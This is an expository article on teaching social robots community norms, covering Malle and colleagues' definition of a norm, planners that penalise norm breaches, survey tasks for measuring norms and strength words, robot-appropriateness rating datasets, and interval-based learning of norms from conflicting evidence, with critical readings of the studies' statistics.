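# Using Learned Community Norms to Change How Social Robots Plan Their Actions

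## What is a norm set, and why give one to a robot?

Social robots are machines that work among people and respond to human social behaviour. They greet visitors at reception desks, bring plates to tables and carry medicine along hospital corridors. People expect different conduct in different places. For example, a robot might roll up to a seated person and ask, at ordinary speaking volume, whether it can bring anything. Restaurant guests expect this of a waiter and would complain if nobody approached them for twenty minutes, but the same question would disturb people in a library reading room.

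A programmer could handle these two rooms with two lines of code. A hospital ward has many more such expectations, most of them unwritten. Researchers in human-robot interaction have therefore proposed finding out what a community requires and forbids in each setting, storing the result, and having the robot's software use it when choosing what to do. The norms that one community holds for one setting form a *norm set*. All of a robot's norm sets, sorted by setting, form its *norm base*.

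### The parts of a norm

The proposal in its general form comes from a group at Brown University around the psychologist Bertram Malle. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, treat a norm as an instruction to do something, or to refrain from it, that holds for one community in one context. Two conditions apply. Enough members of the community must follow the instruction, and enough of them must demand of one another that they follow it. In symbols:

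N = (S, C, A, D_f, P)

The library's rule against talking shows what each letter stands for.

S is the community, which here means the people who use and staff one library. A neighbourhood library where regulars chat over the newspapers may look much the same but have a different norm.

C is the context, which consists of the setting and the agent's role in it. For example, a librarian is allowed to call out that the building closes in ten minutes, but a reader in the same room is not.

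A is the action, in this case talking. Actions can be as narrow as holding out a hand after someone else has done so, or as broad as showing respect.

D_f combines a deontic operator, D, with a force, f. The operator marks the norm as a prescription (the action is required), a prohibition (it is forbidden) or a permission (it is allowed but not required). The force is how strongly people insist on the norm. Malle and colleagues put both on one scale from −1, the strongest prohibition, through 0 for permission, to +1, the strongest prescription. English has words for different strengths, from "suggested" to "required" on the positive side and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" on the negative side. Talking in the library might be at −0.6 and tearing pages out of a book near −1.

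P is prevalence, the share of the community that actually follows the norm. If nine readers in ten keep quiet, P is 0.9.

Force and prevalence usually rise together, but neither determines the other. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, describe declining norms, where people keep demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do. Nearly everyone may also follow a weak norm because they benefit from doing so. A robot that stored only one of the two numbers would misjudge both cases. Since a robot rarely knows either number exactly, it can also store a lower and an upper bound for each.

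Malle and colleagues imagine storing norms in a cube whose axes are context, action and deontic force. Each cell links an action to a context with a certain force, and the slice at a single context is a norm set. Most actions that a robot can perform have no entry in a given slice, and the robot treats them as irrelevant there. This keeps the sets small, which fits the way people list norms when researchers show them pictures of everyday scenes. The cube has no axis for community or prevalence, although the definition includes both, so a robot with one cube has the norms of one community.

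### Rival definitions

Scholars in several disciplines study social norms, and the review article *Social Norms* describes a lack of clarity about what counts as one. Two philosophical accounts matter most for robots, because Malle's group built on both but also departed from them.

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough people know and prefer to follow on condition that they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who do not. On this account, a norm can rest on mistaken beliefs about what others do or think.

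*Explaining Norms* (2013), by Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood, defines norms by people's attitudes rather than their conduct. In this account, a norm exists when a significant share of a group holds the relevant attitudes (they approve of compliance, disapprove of breaches and feel bound themselves) and a significant share knows that the others hold them too.

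Suppose all the readers in a library think phones should stay in pockets, know that the others think so, and look at their phones anyway. Brennan and his co-authors would still say there is a norm. Malle and colleagues would not, because too few people comply. Bicchieri would say that the norm may exist, since people might put their phones away if they saw others doing it, but that nobody is following it. What a robot's builder needs to measure depends on the definition. Using Brennan's, the builder would ask people about their attitudes, and using Bicchieri's, about their beliefs. Using Malle's, the builder would also need to count how many people comply.

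Punishment plays no part in Malle's definition. Malle, Bello and Scheutz concede that violations often lead to criticism or worse, but a community could keep a norm going for years without having to punish anyone. They also distinguish complying with a norm from merely acting in line with it. To comply, an agent must know that others follow the rule and demand that it be followed, and must act for that reason. A robot that lowers its volume because a table holds the entry −0.6 acts in line with the norm, but it is doubtful that the robot complies in their sense.

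### Norms, habits, tastes and laws

Psychologists often divide norms into two kinds. Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, gives the usual definitions: a descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what the group finds acceptable or unacceptable. Lawrence's example of a descriptive norm is quiet in a library, but it fits both definitions, because library users also demand quiet from each other. Malle, Bello and Scheutz avoid this problem by treating the descriptive and the injunctive as two sides of every norm. They measure the descriptive side by prevalence and the injunctive side by demand.

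A norm differs from a widespread preference because people demand that others follow it. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody insists that others do. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people both do it and expect it of everybody else. A *value*, such as honesty or consideration, is an ideal that many different actions can serve. The instruction to keep one's voice down in the reading room, for example, expresses consideration for other readers. But norms don't always serve good values, and a norm can be common, strongly demanded and still bad.

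Laws differ from norms in who makes and enforces them. A legislature writes a law and the state enforces it, while neighbours, colleagues and strangers enforce most norms with a look or a remark. The two overlap, since states turn some norms into laws. Written rules can also help identify norms, and Malle and colleagues want designers of a nursing robot to read hospital manuals and training materials to learn what a ward expects. Under their test, however, a rule in a manual that no nurse follows would not count as a norm.

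### Planners and rewards

A norm set affects what a robot does through its *planner*, the part of the software that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) presents a delivery robot for apartment buildings in Japan. Its planner searches a map for the route with the lowest total penalty. When the robot detects a person ahead, the planner adds a penalty to routes that stray from the left-hand lane, because people in Japan keep left. The route with the lowest total penalty then runs along the left wall.

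Much of the research uses a more general model of planning, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions the robot can take. Its transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to another state, and its reward function assigns a number to each such step. Solving the MDP means finding a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state, that maximizes the total reward the robot can expect over time.

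A small made-up case shows the arithmetic. A library robot has a book to deliver, and a reader's chair blocks the aisle. Each time step costs 1 point. If the robot says "excuse me", the reader moves the chair with probability 0.9. If the robot waits silently, the reader notices it and moves with probability 0.2. Speaking clears the aisle after 1/0.9 attempts on average, about 1.1 steps, and waiting takes 1/0.2, or 5 steps. A robot that cares only about time speaks up. Now add a norm penalty of 4 points for each spoken remark. Speaking costs about 1.1 × (1 + 4), or 5.6 points, waiting still costs 5, and the robot waits. In a restaurant the penalty is zero and the robot speaks. Only the norm set has changed. (A penalty is one way among several for a norm to enter a plan.)

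Malle and colleagues describe a robot that runs a plain MDP as thoroughly selfish because it values an action only for the state the action leads to. Their example is a message that a robot can deliver politely or bluntly. The recipient ends up informed either way, so a robot that scores only this outcome scores both versions the same. Counting the recipient's mood as part of the outcome would require the robot to estimate moods, which is a hard problem of its own. A norm in favour of politeness gives the polite version value directly.

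The charge of selfishness applies more to how designers usually fill in the reward function than to the MDP itself. An MDP can attach a reward or penalty to an action regardless of the state that follows, as the "excuse me" example does. The harder problem is where to get the value of that reward or penalty.

### Why one learned reward is not enough

A robot could learn how to behave from rewards, which are numbers that score its actions. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and adjusts to the rewards it receives. In inverse reinforcement learning, it watches people and infers what rewards would explain their behaviour. Either method could teach a library robot not to greet readers. Malle and colleagues object that a single learned reward, without further structure, does not separate one person's preferences from a community's norms.

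Suppose the reward r for greeting a certain library reader is the sum of her own taste t and the community's norm n, so that r = t + n. The robot learns from her reactions that r = −3. She may dislike chatter in a library that has no rule against greetings (t = −3, n = 0), or she may not mind being greeted but frown because the library expects silence (t = 0, n = −3), or the cause may be a mixture of the two. Her reactions fit all of these explanations equally well. The difference has no effect as long as the robot deals only with her in that room.

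The difference between a preference and a norm matters when a second reader sits down. If the −3 reflected the first reader's preference, the robot should start afresh with him, but if it reflected a norm, the robot should stay quiet. The difference also matters if the first reader then says the robot may talk to her, because she can waive her own preference but can't waive a norm of silence on behalf of everyone else at the table.

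Watching more people helps a robot learn norms, but only up to a point. Malle and colleagues mention learning systems that compare the behaviour of many agents to tell a widely held norm from one person's quirk, but many people can also share a taste. Malle, Bello and Scheutz give the example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. They suggest some clues to the difference. People queue in much the same way but eat ice cream in many different ways. Reactions to deviations are a stronger clue, because others object when someone jumps the queue. To use such clues, a robot has to store who demands what, and of whom, which a single total does not record. This doesn't rule out using rewards. Malle and colleagues favour combining learning with explicit labels for what a community requires and forbids. They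 argue for this but offer no experiment comparing the two designs.

### From a starting norm base to a refined one

Malle and colleagues propose a four-stage procedure for filling a norm base and illustrate it with a robot that assists nurses.

Designers first decide which community the robot will serve and in what role. They then run experiments to identify the norms that community holds for each relevant setting, such as the hallway, the break room and the patient's room, and add more norms from manuals and interviews. The result is a *starting norm base*, which nobody expects to be complete.

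The next step is implementation, at first in software without a robot body. The program stores the starting norm base and plans how to carry out assigned tasks without breaking its norms.

In the evaluation stage, people from the community test the program in a game the group calls the Norm Learning Game. A teacher might tell the program that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants Ms Jones's medication taken to her room. The program proposes a series of actions, and the teacher corrects it. It may have mistaken the setting, missed a norm (such as needing the chief physician's permission to collect pain medication), or given a norm the wrong force, for example by entering through an open door without announcing itself. The corrections turn the starting norm base into a *refined norm base*.

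The cycle then repeats with harder versions. Virtual reality replaces the text game, and the program has to recognise settings from photographs and later from video. A physical robot goes onto the ward only after the evaluations have shown it to be reliable and people have come to trust it. The paper doesn't give a figure for how reliable the robot must be.

The approach is appealing partly because a mistake in a text game harms nobody. The order of the stages also lets the people who will live with the robot correct the designers' list before the robot acts on it. But in 2020 this was still a plan. The group had some data for the first stage and wrote that a full test was yet to come.

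### Do people gain from a norm-following robot?

Researchers usually justify giving robots norms on three grounds: norms make conduct predictable, they help people coordinate, and people trust those who keep them. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) argued in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* that robots acting as collaborators or social partners must be able to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. According to the 2020 paper, robots that ignore norms may also cause damage and will not earn trust. These claims are premises of the research programme, and experiments are needed to test them.

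*Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* (Roesler and colleagues, 2023) surveys researchers in the field on how they think norm-following affects people's view of a robot. Its findings are therefore expert opinion, not measurements of those effects. The paper's stated reason for surveying researchers is that earlier experiments had favoured norm-following robots, but each had looked only at a specific scenario.

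Lawrence's thesis, an early version of the journal review *The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction* (2025), has the broadest collection of measured effects. It covers 69 user studies published up to February 2023. In most of them, people judged robots that followed norms of movement, distance or polite speech to be safer, more likeable or more trustworthy than robots that did not. The thesis describes the results separately and does not pool them into an overall effect, so it does not show how large the benefit is. In some of the studies, people saw a robot only in a video or picture.

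Lawrence tested trust more directly. About 60 people each played a scavenger hunt against a robot with an arm, taking turns to find objects in a laboratory. The robot behaved well for half of them, but for the other half it rammed boxes marked "fragile", ran over its time, made a loud noise in a room where everyone had been asked to keep quiet, and finally took an object from the player's bin. Players who met the badly behaved robot were less willing to rely on it afterwards, scoring 12.57 against 14.65 on a scale from 5 to 25 (p = 0.046). They also reported more discomfort and somewhat less enjoyment.

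The difference in trust is about half a standard deviation, which would matter if it held up. But Lawrence compared the groups on six scales, and a standard correction for that would put the significance threshold near p = 0.008, which only the discomfort result (p = 0.0025) meets. The theft also took two dollars from the player and often lost them the game, whereas players in the other group usually won, so some of the lost trust may be annoyance at losing. The players' ratings of how much each violation bothered them fit this explanation. On average, only the overrun and the theft, the two violations at their direct expense, scored above the middle of the scale. *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment, so it should not count as a replication. It reports that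 the robot's perceived competence also fell, a difference that was not significant in the thesis.

Evidence on coordination and predictability comes from the Japanese delivery robot. Shiba and colleagues had 42 company employees walk towards it along a mock hallway. In one condition, the robot moved from the centre to the left when the person was still eight metres away. In the others, it was already on the left and either kept its speed, slowed down or stopped as the person came near. People rated the early move safer (5.15 on a seven-point scale) and smoother (5.49) than all the alternatives. But they did not walk any faster, which better coordination should have let them do. At blind corners, where the robot could not see people coming, no behaviour did clearly better than the others.

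Participants' remarks fit the idea of predictability better. In a pilot study, some felt uneasy about a robot that just drove along the side, because they could not tell whether it might swerve. In the main study, several said they felt secure once the robot had visibly noticed them. The experiment still provides little evidence about the keep-left norm itself, because the robot kept left in every head-on condition. The conditions differed in how early the robot gave way and how much room it left, since it passed 20 centimetres closer to the wall after the early move.

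Some norm breaches seem to do a robot little harm. Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025), in *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, compared robots that swore after a mistake, such as knocking over a cup, with robots that said something mild like "oops" and robots that said nothing. Across two online studies and one on a campus, all in the United States, robots that said something generally did better than silent ones, and whether they swore made little difference. In the first study, 76 students found the swearing robot less likeable and more uncomfortable to watch, but both differences disappeared when the researchers left out the one curse with a religious meaning. The same students also found the swearing funnier and felt closer to the robot. A norm base that gave different words different force could capture this pattern, but a blanket rule of politeness would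 miss it.

Copying what a person would do doesn't always work best either. In a study included in Lawrence's review, people found a robot less intrusive when it waited for a lift in a fixed place outside the queue. A robot programmed from human norms would probably have joined the queue, as a person would.

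## How can a community's norms be measured?

The simplest way to find out what people expect in a library is to ask them. Malle's group does this with two experimental tasks, norm generation and norm detection. They resemble the two usual memory tests, in which people either recall the words on a list or pick them out from among others.

### Typing norms from a picture

In the generation task, participants see a picture of an everyday scene and type what one should or shouldn't do there. They first read a sentence that gives them a role, such as waiter in a restaurant. Then the picture appears with a question below it. Some participants read "What are you supposed to do here?", which elicits prescriptions, and others read "What are you not allowed to do here?", which elicits prohibitions. Everyone has up to 60 seconds to type as many answers as come to mind.

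Malle and colleagues gave this task to 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The eight scenes were a library, a boardroom, a beach, a cave, a restaurant, a public bathroom, a jogging path and a vegetable harvest. Each participant saw four of the scenes and answered the same question about each. Two research assistants merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read a book". The researchers counted how many participants typed each norm and kept the ten most frequent for each scene and question.

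Participants typed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene, and they agreed less about the prohibitions. On average across scenes, 77% of participants typed the most frequent prescription and 19% typed the tenth most frequent. For prohibitions, the shares were 53% and 15%.

Prescriptions were also more specific to a single scene than prohibitions were. Of the 80 top-ten prescriptions (ten for each of eight scenes), 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene. The paper reports 37 of 80 (46%) for prohibitions, but it also counts 41 repeated prohibitions, which leaves 39 unique ones. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) gives a matching figure of 48.8%. It is a fuller account that seems to use the same data plus a group that answered a question about permissions. By either count, about half of the prohibitions appeared in more than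 one scene, compared with one in eight prescriptions.

An earlier paper, *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017), gives higher figures. It describes a generation study with 100 participants in which 95% of the top seven prescriptions and 84% of the top seven permissions were unique to one scene. The shorter list may explain part of the difference, because it leaves less room for repeats.

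Malle and colleagues ran a follow-up, with 120 people per type of norm, that checked whether people simply type whatever a picture brings to mind. When they asked what came to mind in the restaurant scene, only one of the top ten prescriptions had a match among the top ten answers. The follow-up also replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden", because people process negations more slowly and the original wording might have reduced the number of prohibitions they typed. Participants still typed fewer prohibitions and agreed less about them. This replicates the earlier finding, but the same laboratory ran both studies.

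### Recognising norms from a list

Free listing depends on what a person happens to think of in a minute, whereas the detection task supplies the actions. Participants see a scene and then 14 actions, one after another, and press a key to answer "yes" or "no" to a question such as "Are you forbidden to do this here?" Seven of the actions are local, meaning those that people in the generation task typed most often for that scene. The other seven are nonlocal, taken from the top answers for other scenes.

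Malle and colleagues ran the task in 2020 with 100 people and four scenes. The 2021 account describes a study that used all eight scenes and started with 360 recruits. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle had already reported a detection study of that size in 2017, so the two reports probably describe the same people and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

| | "Yes" to local actions | "Yes" to nonlocal actions | Time for local "yes" | Time for nonlocal "yes" |
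|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions, 2020 | 92–93% | 48–52% | 1.10–1.16 s | 1.29–1.38 s |
| Prohibitions, 2020 | 77–82% | 70–72% | about 1.4–1.5 s | about 1.4–1.5 s |
| Prescriptions, 2021 | 95% | 51% | 1.09 s | 1.33 s |
| Prohibitions, 2021 | 83% | 68% | 1.52 s | 1.37 s |

(The ranges for 2020 cover two wordings of each question.)

For prescriptions, people accepted nearly all the local actions (those that belonged to the scene) and about half of the nonlocal ones. They were about a quarter of a second faster on the local actions, which suggests that seeing the picture had already brought those norms to mind. For prohibitions, they accepted somewhat fewer local actions and many more nonlocal ones, and were slow on both. In 2021 they were slower on local prohibitions than on nonlocal ones, but a further replication with new scenes, still in progress at the time, showed no difference, so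 the reversal may be due to chance.

Malle and colleagues also express the gap as d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well people tell two sets of items apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of local actions a person accepts, and F is the share of nonlocal ones. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who accepts both kinds at the same rate scores 0. Participants' scores averaged 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions.

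The researchers conclude that people have difficulty telling one scene's prohibitions from another's. But this calculation counts every "yes" to a nonlocal action as an error, even though the "yes" is often correct. If people typed a ban on shouting for the boardroom, for example, it would also apply in the library. The low score may therefore partly reflect how widely prohibitions apply. That can't fully explain the score, because people also accepted fewer of the local prohibitions.

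The 2021 rates for local norms are also slightly inflated. The researchers dropped 17 people who had accepted five or fewer of the 28 local actions, reasoning that they were uncooperative or had misunderstood the task. This was probably true of most of them, but a measure of agreement is less meaningful when it excludes the strongest dissenters. Including all 17 would have lowered the overall rate by four or five percentage points.

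### Why prohibitions are hard to collect

People report prohibitions less consistently than any other kind of norm, which is awkward for robot builders because prohibitions are the easiest kind to put into a planner. The program can discard every plan that contains the forbidden action. A prescription takes more work because the robot has to adopt a new goal and fit it in with its others.

Malle and colleagues suggest that a place brings prescriptions to mind because people entering it need to know what to do. They need to recall a prohibition only when they are considering the prohibited action, and recalling bans on things they would never think of doing would waste effort. For example, no beach needs an explicit rule against murder, but a beach that prohibits nudity needs one because other beaches permit it.

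The prohibitions that people leave out because they are obvious may be the ones a robot needs most, since it lacks people's sense of what is unacceptable. For example, a planner searching for the shortest route across a beach will consider driving over somebody's picnic blanket, an action few participants would think to type.

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest relying mainly on prescriptions, the short list of things a robot is supposed to do in a given setting. The robot would compare each goal with this list and ask a person if it found no match. This would stop it from taking up strange goals but would do less to prevent strange ways of reaching good ones. For example, a robot that is supposed to bring someone a drink could still cross the blanket to do it.

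The detection task offers another solution, because a robot can perform only a limited number of actions. Suppose it can perform 50 actions in 12 settings. That makes 600 questions of the form "Is this forbidden here?", which one person could answer in 15 minutes at a second and a half each. The difficult part is then describing the actions. "Carry a tray" might be fine in general but forbidden within arm's reach of a sleeping patient, and each such distinction adds questions.

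Manuals and interviews can fill some of the gaps. Hospital manuals list many prohibitions, and an interviewer can describe a particular robot action to a nurse and ask what would be wrong with it.

### How strongly does a community insist?

The two tasks show whether people think a norm applies but not how strongly they insist on it. To measure strength, *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle, 2020) tested whether people agree on how to order everyday English words such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden" from weak to strong. In the first of four online studies, 120 people ranked 23 words for either prescriptions or prohibitions. In the second, other participants rated similar words on a numerical scale, and their average ratings correlated almost perfectly with the earlier rankings (r = 0.98).

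The last study, with usable data from 190 participants, produced the final scale. Participants imagined joining a new community and being told, for example, that "doing this is barred". They then rated from 1 to 11 how strongly the community tries to deter the behaviour or, for prescriptions, how strongly it wants the behaviour. Malle kept the words whose average positions were clearly distinct in both rankings and ratings.

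| Prescriptions | Mean strength | Prohibitions | Mean strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

Agreement was high, with the correlation between one person's ordering and the group's averaging between 0.74 and 0.83, even before Malle removed the few people whose orderings ran opposite to everyone else's. These words are a practical vocabulary for teaching a robot, since most people can say whether something is frowned upon or forbidden but would struggle to choose between scores of −0.4 and −0.5.

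Turning the words into numbers for a planner is riskier. Malle leaves open whether the scale is ordinal, so that only the order of the words means anything, or whether equal gaps between ratings are equal differences in strength. If a designer assumes equal gaps and rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, "frowned upon" becomes a penalty of about 0.33 and "forbidden" one of 0.96. Three frowned-upon acts add up to a penalty of 0.98, so a robot that has to choose between them and one forbidden act will choose the forbidden act. The ratings don't support that choice, because nobody asked participants how many small breaches equal a large one.

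The participants also rated the words without reference to any particular action, but an "unacceptable" joke and an "unacceptable" injury may not be equally serious. Malle and colleagues propose using the words in the questions for the generation and detection tasks, for instance by asking what is "required" in a scene and what is only "suggested", which would tie each degree of force to actual norms.

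### What the two tasks miss

Neither task measures prevalence, the share of a community that actually follows a norm. Malle and colleagues take the share of people who say that a norm applies as an index of prevalence, but everybody can agree that one is supposed to wash one's hands in a public bathroom while many walk straight out. (People may also report norms they privately reject.)

Another problem is that the participants may not belong to the community whose norms are being measured. They were online workers, apparently in the United States. In the 2021 generation study, their average age was 35 and 82% were white. They had no known connection with any particular library, so their answers describe what similar Americans expect of libraries in general. The data would not show the norms of a neighbourhood branch where regulars chat over the newspapers. A hospital that wanted to measure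 its own norms would have to run the tasks with its own nurses and patients, and none of the eight scenes is set in a hospital.

A still picture has no sound and doesn't show what happened before or after. It can show a boardroom, but it can hardly show whether the meeting has just ended. Malle and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose scenes very unlike each other. A cave and a restaurant have few norms in common. The patient's room, hallway and break room of one ward would probably share more, so the high figures for uniqueness may not apply where a robot has to tell similar settings apart.

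Free listing also misses norms that seem too obvious to type. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017), only 32% of participants typed "being quiet" when asked what one is allowed to do in a library. Other participants judged the seven most frequent answers, including "being quiet", and accepted them 99% of the time. The 2021 data contain a similar gap. Anything prescribed must also be permitted, yet 30 of the 80 top-ten prescriptions were missing from the top-ten permissions for the same scenes.

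That makes the choice of cut-off important. If a designer includes only norms that at least half the participants typed, the average figures from 2020 leave two prescriptions and one prohibition per scene. A cut-off of one third leaves four prescriptions and three prohibitions. Taking the top ten regardless, as the researchers did, includes norms with very little support. Each scene and question had only about 20 respondents, so a prohibition at 15% was typed by about three people, and the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

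The cut-off depends on how the researchers merge answers. In the 2017 work, Sarathy and colleagues counted "listening" and "listening to music" as separate answers. Merging them would raise agreement, and might also turn two norms that each look unique to one scene into a single norm shared by both scenes. A sensible compromise is to gather candidates through generation, with a low agreement threshold, and use detection to decide which to keep. Someone still has to decide whether 70% agreement is enough, and people accepted nonlocal prohibitions at about that rate.

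### Asking about the robot itself

In both of Malle's tasks, people judge what a person may do, whereas Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020) asked people to judge a robot's actions. In *Mind Your Manners!*, they built a dataset called MANNERS-DB from 1,000 computer-generated pictures of a robot in a living room. The pictures vary in 29 features, such as how many people are present, how far away they are, whether there is a child or an animal, and whether music is playing. English-speaking online workers rated how appropriate it would be for the robot to vacuum, mop, carry food, start a conversation and so on, from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"). The 16 actions included two versions of most tasks, one done in an area around the robot and the other done while heading in a given direction. Each picture received 15 sets of ratings.

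The ratings changed with the arrangement of the room. People rated vacuuming and carrying large objects as less appropriate when the robot was very close to someone, but they rated starting a conversation as more appropriate as the robot came closer and faced the person. A norm set with one entry for "vacuuming in the living room" would not capture these differences. The method also covers unspoken prohibitions, because people rate every action on the list, including those they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

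Tjomsland and colleagues report good reliability, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.885 for one set of actions and 0.851 for the other. Alpha measures how consistently a set of scores rises and falls together, and it increases with the number of scores. If alpha was calculated across the 15 raters, a value of 0.885 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.34 between pairs of raters. The average rating would then be reliable even though individual raters often disagreed.

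Later versions are larger and cover more places. According to *GRACE* (2024), a paper on generating appropriate robot actions, MANNERS-DB+ has 1,000 scenes for each of three robots, with ratings of nine actions and written explanations from 9,238 people. Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Context*, add OfficeDB, with 3,000 scenes from offices, a hallway and a meeting room. With their data, researchers can check whether an action that people welcome at home bothers them at work, which they could not do with scenes from a single living room.

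These ratings have a limitation too, because they can't show what a robot must do. The scale runs from inappropriate to appropriate, so it can only separate what the robot mustn't do from what it may do. A score of 5 for serving drinks doesn't show whether anyone would complain if the robot served none. To find that out, a designer still needs Malle's question about what one is "supposed to" do.

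Averaging also removes information. Karpinski and colleagues treat the average rating of each action in each scene as the correct answer for a robot to learn. An average of 3 might mean that all the raters were lukewarm about the robot starting a conversation, or that half liked the idea and half hated it. In the first case the robot can go ahead with little risk, but in the second it should probably find out whom it is dealing with.

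## How can a robot learn norms from people?

Surveys can supply a starting set of norms, but a robot placed in a particular library has to learn the rest there, from what people do, tell it and object to. This evidence arrives gradually and often conflicts. In its first hour, the robot might pass forty silent readers, two whispering students, a child running between the shelves and a "no talking" sign.

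### Storing a belief as an interval

Sarathy and colleagues developed a method for handling such evidence in their 2017 paper on changing contexts. The robot stores each norm with an *uncertainty interval* [α, β]. The lower bound, α, is the weight of evidence that the norm holds. The upper bound, β, is 1 minus the weight of evidence that it doesn't hold. The difference between the bounds is the weight that remains undecided. The mathematics comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which engineers use to combine readings from several sensors.

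A single probability of 0.5 that talking is forbidden could mean that the robot's evidence is evenly split or that it has no evidence. An interval distinguishes these cases, since it is [0.5, 0.5] for evenly split evidence and [0, 1] for no evidence.

Sarathy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot's beliefs about a library:

| Norm | Interval |
|---|---|
| Required to be quiet | [0.9, 1] |
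| Permitted to read | [0.8, 0.95] |
| Forbidden to yell | [0.9, 1] |
| Required to talk | [0, 0.3] |
| Forbidden to talk | [0.3, 0.6] |

This robot is nearly sure that yelling is forbidden and fairly sure that nobody has to talk. It can't tell whether talking is forbidden, because the evidence for a ban has a weight of 0.3, the evidence against it 0.4, and the remaining 0.3 supports neither side. These numbers measure how certain the robot is about a rule, which is different from the rule's deontic force, or how strongly people insist on it. A robot can be certain that a rule exists even if people insist on it only mildly.

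New evidence moves both bounds. A source, which can be a reader, a librarian or a sign, endorses a norm, denies it or leaves it open. The robot then calculates

new = p1 × old + p2 × evidence, with p1 + p2 = 1

where p1 is the weight of what the robot already believes and p2 the weight of the new evidence. An endorsement counts as 1 for both bounds and a denial as 0 for both.

If p1 = 0.8 and a robot has no evidence about a norm, its interval is [0, 1]. When one source endorses the norm, the lower bound becomes 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the upper bound becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, so the interval is [0.2, 1]. If the next source denies the norm, both bounds shrink by a fifth, to [0.16, 0.8].

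This calculation treats each source as certain for or against the norm. A student who whispers while wondering whether that's allowed counts as much as one who knows the rules. The general form of the method can handle less certain evidence. For example, a hesitant source might supply [0.5, 1], which would raise the lower bound from 0 to only 0.1. But the algorithm that Sarathy and colleagues tested used yes-or-no answers.

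Sources can also differ in reliability, so the method gives each one a weight, which would most naturally be p2 in the formula. If a librarian has p2 = 0.4, her denial would change the robot's interval from [0, 1] to [0, 0.6]. If a child has p2 = 0.05, the child's endorsement would then change the interval only to [0.05, 0.62]. The paper gives no procedure for choosing these weights.

Each update multiplies the width of the interval by p1, whatever the source said. After ten sources at p1 = 0.8, the interval is about 0.11 wide, whether the ten agreed or split evenly. So the width shows how much evidence the robot has, and disagreement affects only where the interval lies. A narrow interval can still shift noticeably. After twenty sources the robot's interval might be [0.50, 0.51], but a single denial would move it to [0.40, 0.41]. A smaller p2 makes the belief steadier but slower to respond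 when people's conduct changes.

### A walk from a library to a boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated agents that walk from a library into a boardroom. The agents learned from the detection experiment rather than by watching people. They received participants' answers about whether an action was permitted, one participant at a time. One agent always knew which room it was in. The other lost track near the threshold and attributed what it learned there to both rooms, in varying degrees.

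| | Participants who said it was permitted | Agent sure of the room | Agent unsure of the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking, boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking, library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |

The agent that knew its location learned ten norms for which there were data, and all ten intervals contain the share of participants who had said yes. Each interval is about 0.37 wide, even the one for reading in the library, which every participant considered permitted. The formula would give the same width if everybody agreed, although Sarathy and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to imperfect agreement among people.

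The other agent's results are more worrying. Evidence from the threshold counted for both rooms, so this agent had more evidence and most of its intervals are narrower, at about 0.22. But six of the ten do not contain the participants' figure. The agent also formed a belief about drinking in the library, [0.29, 0.89], although the data contained no answers about drinking there. Sarathy and colleagues had predicted that this agent would go wrong, and they see it as a strength of the method that two agents with different senses end up with different beliefs. In a real building, though, a robot's uncertainty about which room it is in would not be reflected in its uncertainty about the norm. Each result comes from a single run.

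### Why watching people is not enough

The simulated agents were given yes-or-no answers, but a robot that learns by watching has to infer them from what people do, which is harder. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that a person who is quiet in a library can count as endorsing the requirement to be quiet, but she may be quiet because she came alone.

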